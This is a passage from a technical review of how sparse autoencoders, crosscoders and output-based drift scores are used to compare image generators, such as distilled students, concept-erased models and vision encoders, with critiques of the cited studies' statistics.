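Edits disturbed the rest of the picture about 1.5 times as much on the teacher as on the student. The dense reference showed the same increase, so the borrowed directions probably did not cause it. The teacher receives the edit at each of its denoising steps, which gives the edit more chances to spread.

Successful transfer shows that the two models share directions. For SDXL Turbo that is not very surprising, since adversarial distillation starts the student from the weights of a trained diffusion model. But transfer can't reveal a feature that only the second model has, because the borrowed dictionary has no entry for it. Suppose the teacher's activation is

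$$h = \sum_i s_i f_i + a\,u$$

where the $f_i$ are the student's decoder directions and $u$ is a direction for something that only the teacher represents. If $u$ is perpendicular to every $f_i$, the whole term $a\,u$ ends up in the reconstruction error. If that term carries 2% of the variance, explained variance drops by two points, which is easy to overlook in a curve. In practice the drop could be smaller still. The SDXL Turbo dictionaries have 5,120 directions in a space of 1,280 dimensions, so some of them will overlap with $u$, and the SAE will describe part of the teacher's private concept with unrelated features. Steering tests can't find the missing feature either, because they only try features that the dictionary contains.

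A better test would train an SAE on each model and apply both SAEs to both models. If the teacher's SAE explained 80% of the variance in the teacher's activations and the student's SAE explained only 74%, the six-point gap would roughly indicate how much the student's SAE misses. Researchers could then look for what is missing in the activations where the gap is largest. Neither study trained an SAE on the teacher, so their results don't show how much was lost in the transfer.

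Two models can also share directions and still behave differently. Gandikota and Bau (2025), in *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models*, tested Concept Sliders, small learned changes to a generator's weights that strengthen or weaken an attribute such as "big eyes". Sliders trained on a base model worked on its distilled version without retraining, and vice versa. But the distilled models produced much less varied pictures from different starting noise.

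To find out why, Gandikota and Bau displayed each model's estimate of the finished picture at every step. The distilled models settled on the overall structure almost immediately after the first step, while the base models developed it over several steps. Gandikota and Bau then ran the base model for the first step only and the distilled model for the rest. Compared with the base model alone, this gave more variety and took 0.64 seconds per picture instead of 9.22.

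So the difference users notice comes mostly from the first step. A test of shared directions would miss it, and a crosscoder that only sorted features into shared and model-specific might too. To find it, researchers would also have to compare when the shared features become active and how much their activations vary with the starting noise.

### A separate dictionary for each model

An SAE trained on one model can miss features found only in another. Training a separate SAE on each model avoids this problem, but matching features between SAEs is unreliable, so researchers have mostly compared summary measures, such as how specific the features are. In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2024) compared such measures across layers, noise levels and generators.

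The study used photographs rather than generated pictures. The denoiser processed each noised photograph with an empty prompt, and the activations from all positions were pooled into one vector per photograph, which has 1,280 numbers for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A separate k-sparse autoencoder with k = 32 was trained for each layer, noise level or model. This design shows what a denoiser extracts from a picture, but not how it uses a prompt. Because of the pooling, it also can't show where in the picture a feature is active.

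Their main measure uses the photographs' class labels, which the SAE never receives. For each of the 1,000 most active features, they take the ten photographs that activate it most and compute the standard deviation of the ten class labels. A low value should mean that the feature activates mainly on photographs of one class.

This measure depends on class numbers, which are arbitrary. If five of a feature's photographs belong to class 3 and five to class 4, the standard deviation is 0.5. If the second five belong to class 33 instead, it is 15, even though the feature still mixes two classes. Averaging over 1,000 features removes much of this distortion, so comparing layers on one dataset is reasonable, but values from datasets with different numbers of classes are not comparable.

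In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the layer with the most specific features depended on the photographs. On pictures of pets, features from the second upsampling block were the purest and often matched a single breed, such as Samoyed or Keeshond. Bottleneck features grouped animals in similar positions, and features from the third upsampling block responded to textures such as grass. On ImageNet and on Caltech-101, a set of very different objects, bottleneck features were purer than those from the second upsampling block. On Caltech-101, the bottleneck features separated sailing ships from elephants, while those from the second upsampling block picked out sketches or objects on a white background. Kim and colleagues suggest that coarse shape is enough to tell a ship from an elephant but not one breed of dog from another.

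They also asked GPT-4o to judge the top pictures of 100 features from each layer on the pet photographs:

| Layer | Fine-grained | Moderately detailed | Very coarse | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 25% | 52% | 22% | 1% |
| First upsampling block | 33% | 46% | 20% | 1% |
| Second upsampling block | 47% | 41% | 11% | 1% |
| Third upsampling block | 28% | 50% | 20% | 2% |

With 100 features per layer, a gap of about 13 points could arise by chance. The second upsampling block's lead is just large enough to suggest a real difference, and the order of the other three is unclear. Kim and colleagues call GPT-4o's answers noisy and rely mainly on the class labels.

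Small classifiers trained directly on the same layers' activations provided a check that doesn't depend on SAEs. The second upsampling block gave the best accuracy on the pets and on a set of aircraft photographs. Its lead over the bottleneck was much smaller on Caltech-101, and accuracy fell sharply from the third upsampling block onward. The agreement with the SAE results makes it less likely that the pattern on the pets is an artifact of SAE training.

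They conclude more broadly that the level of detail the features capture varies with the noise level, the architecture, the training data, the design of the attention layers, and whether the model works on latent images or pixels. Released generators usually differ in several of these respects at once, so a difference between two of them rarely has one identifiable cause. The reversal between pets and Caltech-101 also suggests that the ranking of two models could flip when they are compared on a different kind of picture.

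Ellement's student project, *Evaluating Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, has instructive problems. It used ESD to erase "cat" from one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and "Van Gogh" from another, then trained a separate SAE on each. It compared relations between concepts rather than matching features. For each animal, it averaged the feature activations over prompts for that animal and subtracted the average for unrelated prompts. It then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting directions.

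The similarity between the cat and dog directions was 0.68 in the baseline and 0.83 in the copy without "cat". The similarity between the general animal and dog directions rose from 0.59 to 0.87, and all eight pairs became more alike. Ellement concludes that erasing "cat" merged the representations of different animals into a more general one.

Comparing relations is a useful idea because it doesn't require matching features between dictionaries, but the evidence is weak. The baseline was the copy without "Van Gogh", not the original model. The SAEs also reconstructed poorly. When their reconstructions replaced the generator's activations, a prompt for a dog produced blobs of fur, eyes and paws. An SAE that failed to distinguish the animals would raise the similarities even if the generator still distinguished them. Training two SAEs with different seeds on one unedited model would show how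 much the similarities change because of the seed alone.

### Comparing the finished pictures

An SAE can also compare two generators without using the activations of either. In *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, Bohacek and colleagues (2025) used an SAE to split each picture's features from the vision encoder DINOv2 into concepts. Comparing each concept's average activation in generated pictures and in the training data shows which concepts are rarer or more common in the generated pictures. They call these suppressed and exaggerated concepts blindspots.

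Laria, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DriftScope*, turned the method on pairs of generators, one original and one edited. They took 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB and generated each picture twice, once with each model, from the same starting noise. For concept $k$ with activation $\varepsilon_k$, the drift score is

$$\omega(k) = \text{sigmoid}\big(\text{mean } \varepsilon_k \text{ after editing} - \text{mean } \varepsilon_k \text{ before}\big)$$

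A score of 0.5 means the concept has not changed on average, a score near 0 means it has become much weaker, and a score near 1 means it has become much stronger.

Some of the edits removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and others taught a model a new concept, such as a particular dog, from a few pictures. As a control, Laria and colleagues generated two sets of pictures with the same unedited model and prompts but different starting noise. The control scores clustered tightly around 0.5, while most of the edited models gave many scores near 0 or 1, including for concepts unrelated to the edit.

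The control is fairly strict because its two sets of pictures started from different noise, while the edited and original models started from the same noise. It rules out random variation between pictures as the explanation, but it doesn't show which changes matter, since a general loss of sharpness could also change many DINOv2 features.

The score can also miss the complete loss of a rare concept. Suppose a concept appears in 1% of pictures, always with an activation of 10, so that its mean is 0.1. If it disappears completely, the score is sigmoid(−0.1), or about 0.475, which is close to the 0.5 that indicates no change. A concept that appears in half the pictures with the same activation has a mean of 5. If it becomes half as common, the score is sigmoid(−2.5), or about 0.08. Common, strong concepts are therefore more likely to get extreme scores.

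The second test in *DriftScope* checks for damage to particular classes. For every class in a standard image dataset, the generator makes 240 pictures, and the average of their CLIP embeddings becomes the class's prototype. Each test picture is then assigned to the class with the nearest prototype. If the generator no longer draws a class properly, that class's prototype moves and accuracy should fall.

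The clearest example is SPM, which removes a concept by training a small module for it. FID between pictures from the original and edited models was only 3.6, so the two sets looked almost the same overall. But accuracy on one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fell by up to 18.9 percentage points. EraseDiff, which retrains the weights, did far more damage. Accuracy on its worst CIFAR-10 class fell by 91.9 points, and its FID of 322 made the damage obvious.

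FID misses the SPM damage because it summarises all the pictures at once, so a change in a few of them hardly affects it. However, the 18.9-point drop is the worst result among ten classes, so chance may explain part of it. If chance alone moved each class's accuracy with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the worst of ten would fall by about $1.5\tau$ on average. To explain the whole drop, $\tau$ would have to be about 12 points, which seems like a lot with 240 pictures per class. A fall in accuracy also doesn't prove that the class itself was damaged. For example, if the edit changes how the model draws horses, the horse prototype may move closer to real deer, which lowers accuracy on deer.

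The evidence of uneven damage is weaker for added concepts. Laria and colleagues used DreamBooth, a common fine-tuning method, to teach Stable Diffusion 1.5 ten concepts, each in a separate model. Accuracy on a set of flowers fell by 2.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12.2. They infer that most classes were unaffected and some were badly damaged. But they say the standard deviation was calculated across the ten concepts, so it mainly reflects how much the damage varied from concept to concept and doesn't directly show how it varied among the flowers.

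These comparisons use the generators' outputs rather than their internal activations. The features come from DINOv2, so a bicycle feature shows that the edited model draws bicycles less often, but not whether the model has lost the concept or only stopped using it. The method also can't detect internal differences that don't affect the images. However, it works on any two generators, whatever their latent spaces or schedules, including those available only through a company's own service.

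*DriftScope* also includes a tool that does use the models' internals, though without an SAE. A language model fills the gaps in a prompt, and gradient descent adjusts the language model's input to find words that maximize the difference between the two generators' cross-attention maps for the same noise. The tool then ranks the words by how much their maps differ, which gives a short list to check, including words that nobody thought to test.

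The tool assumes that both models come from the same original model. Laria and colleagues contrast it with CompCon, by Dunlap and colleagues, which searches for visual attributes that differ between two independently trained generators. They point out that such models differ in architecture, data and training procedure at once, so nobody can tell which of these caused a difference. A crosscoder wouldn't solve this problem, because it could show that only one of two models has a certain feature but couldn't show why.

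### Joint dictionaries

As of early December 2026, searches had found no crosscoder trained on a base image generator and its fine-tuned version, or on a teacher and its distilled student. The searches did not separately cover autoregressive generators, which build a picture piece by piece much as language models write text, so such a crosscoder is somewhat more likely to exist for them.

Producing properly matched pairs of activations is probably harder than producing enough of them. The amount of data is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the main comparisons in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* used 100 million pairs each, and Surkov and colleagues collected nearly four times as many activations for each SDXL Turbo block.

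The nearest published evidence on images comes from vision encoders, which don't generate images. Several methods learn one set of features for a group of encoders. According to Zhu and Luo, Universal Sparse Autoencoders pick one encoder at random at each training step, compute feature activations from its vectors alone, and use those activations to reconstruct the vectors of all the other encoders. *SPARC* (2025) goes further by forcing every model to activate the same features for the same picture. This makes the features easy to compare, but the agreement isn't evidence that the models are alike, because the method imposes it.

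Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, separate shared content from private content. Their method, GB-SAE, first multiplies each model's vectors by a fixed random matrix so that all have the same length. One TopK encoder, the same for every model, then computes a list of feature activations $z$. A learned gate $g$, with one value between 0 and 1 for each feature, divides every activation between a shared dictionary $D^{\text{sh}}$ and a private dictionary $D^{\text{pr}}_i$ for model $i$:

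$$\hat a_i = (g \odot z_i)\,D^{\text{sh}} + \big((1-g)\odot z_i\big)\,D^{\text{pr}}_i$$

If a feature has an activation of 4 and a gate value of 0.9, 3.6 goes to the shared dictionary and 0.4 to the private one. A penalty on $g(1-g)$ pushes the gates toward 0 or 1. One reconstruction loss uses both dictionaries, and a second uses only the shared one. Another loss encourages different models to activate the same shared features, with similar strength, on the same picture.

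Unlike a crosscoder feature, a shared feature in GB-SAE has only one decoder vector, and all the models use it. Zhu and Luo trained it on ImageNet pictures with the final-layer vectors of three encoders, ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2. Their score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average:

| Part of GB-SAE | Score |
|---|---|
| Both dictionaries together | 0.60 |
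| Shared dictionary alone | 0.54 |
| Private dictionaries alone | 0.11 |
| Private dictionaries on what the shared one missed | 0.135 |

The figures are consistent. The shared dictionary leaves 0.46 unexplained, and the private dictionaries recover 13.5% of that, so together they explain $0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.135 \approx 0.60$.

The ratio of 0.54 to 0.60 does not show that the three encoders are 90% alike. The loss for the shared dictionary alone pushes as much content as possible into it and leaves the remainder to the private ones. Neither the shared nor the private dictionaries capture the other 40% of the variation, which could well include much of what is specific to each model.

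The shared dictionary could also score well without the models sharing its entries. Random matrices don't align the models' vectors, so a dog may have one direction for ViT and an unrelated one for SigLIP, and a large enough dictionary could hold a separate entry for each. The alignment loss discourages this, and two tests suggest that it works at least partly. Matching reconstructed vectors from one model against another model's vectors identified the same picture far more often than with earlier methods. The shared dictionary also reconstructed vectors from CLIP, which was not used in training, about 50% better than predicting the average.

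This is encouraging for image generators because it shows that one dictionary can work for vision models with different architectures and training goals. But the encoders all received the same clean picture, and GB-SAE used only their final layers. GB-SAE also has no way to match the noise that two denoisers receive.

The best template for comparing a teacher with its student comes from work on language models. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains one crosscoder jointly on the teacher, the student before distillation and the student afterwards. It centres each model's activations and divides them by a single number so that their total variance is 1, which puts models of different widths on the same scale. The trained crosscoder can be applied to other students without retraining, and it reconstructs their activations as well as those of the models it was trained on.

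Including the third model, the original student, helps researchers distinguish features acquired through distillation from those the student already had. If a feature has a long decoder vector in the teacher and the distilled student but not in the original student, the student probably acquired it through distillation. If the vector is long only in the teacher, distillation didn't pass the feature on. These interpretations could be wrong, because crosscoders can make a feature look specific to some models when it isn't.

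A crosscoder comparison of SDXL Turbo with its teacher, SDXL, may not need the third model. If SDXL Turbo's training started from SDXL's weights, the teacher and the student before distillation are the same network, so a crosscoder on two models would cover the teacher and the student both before and after distillation. A three-model crosscoder would be more useful for a student that starts from other weights or has a different architecture from its teacher.
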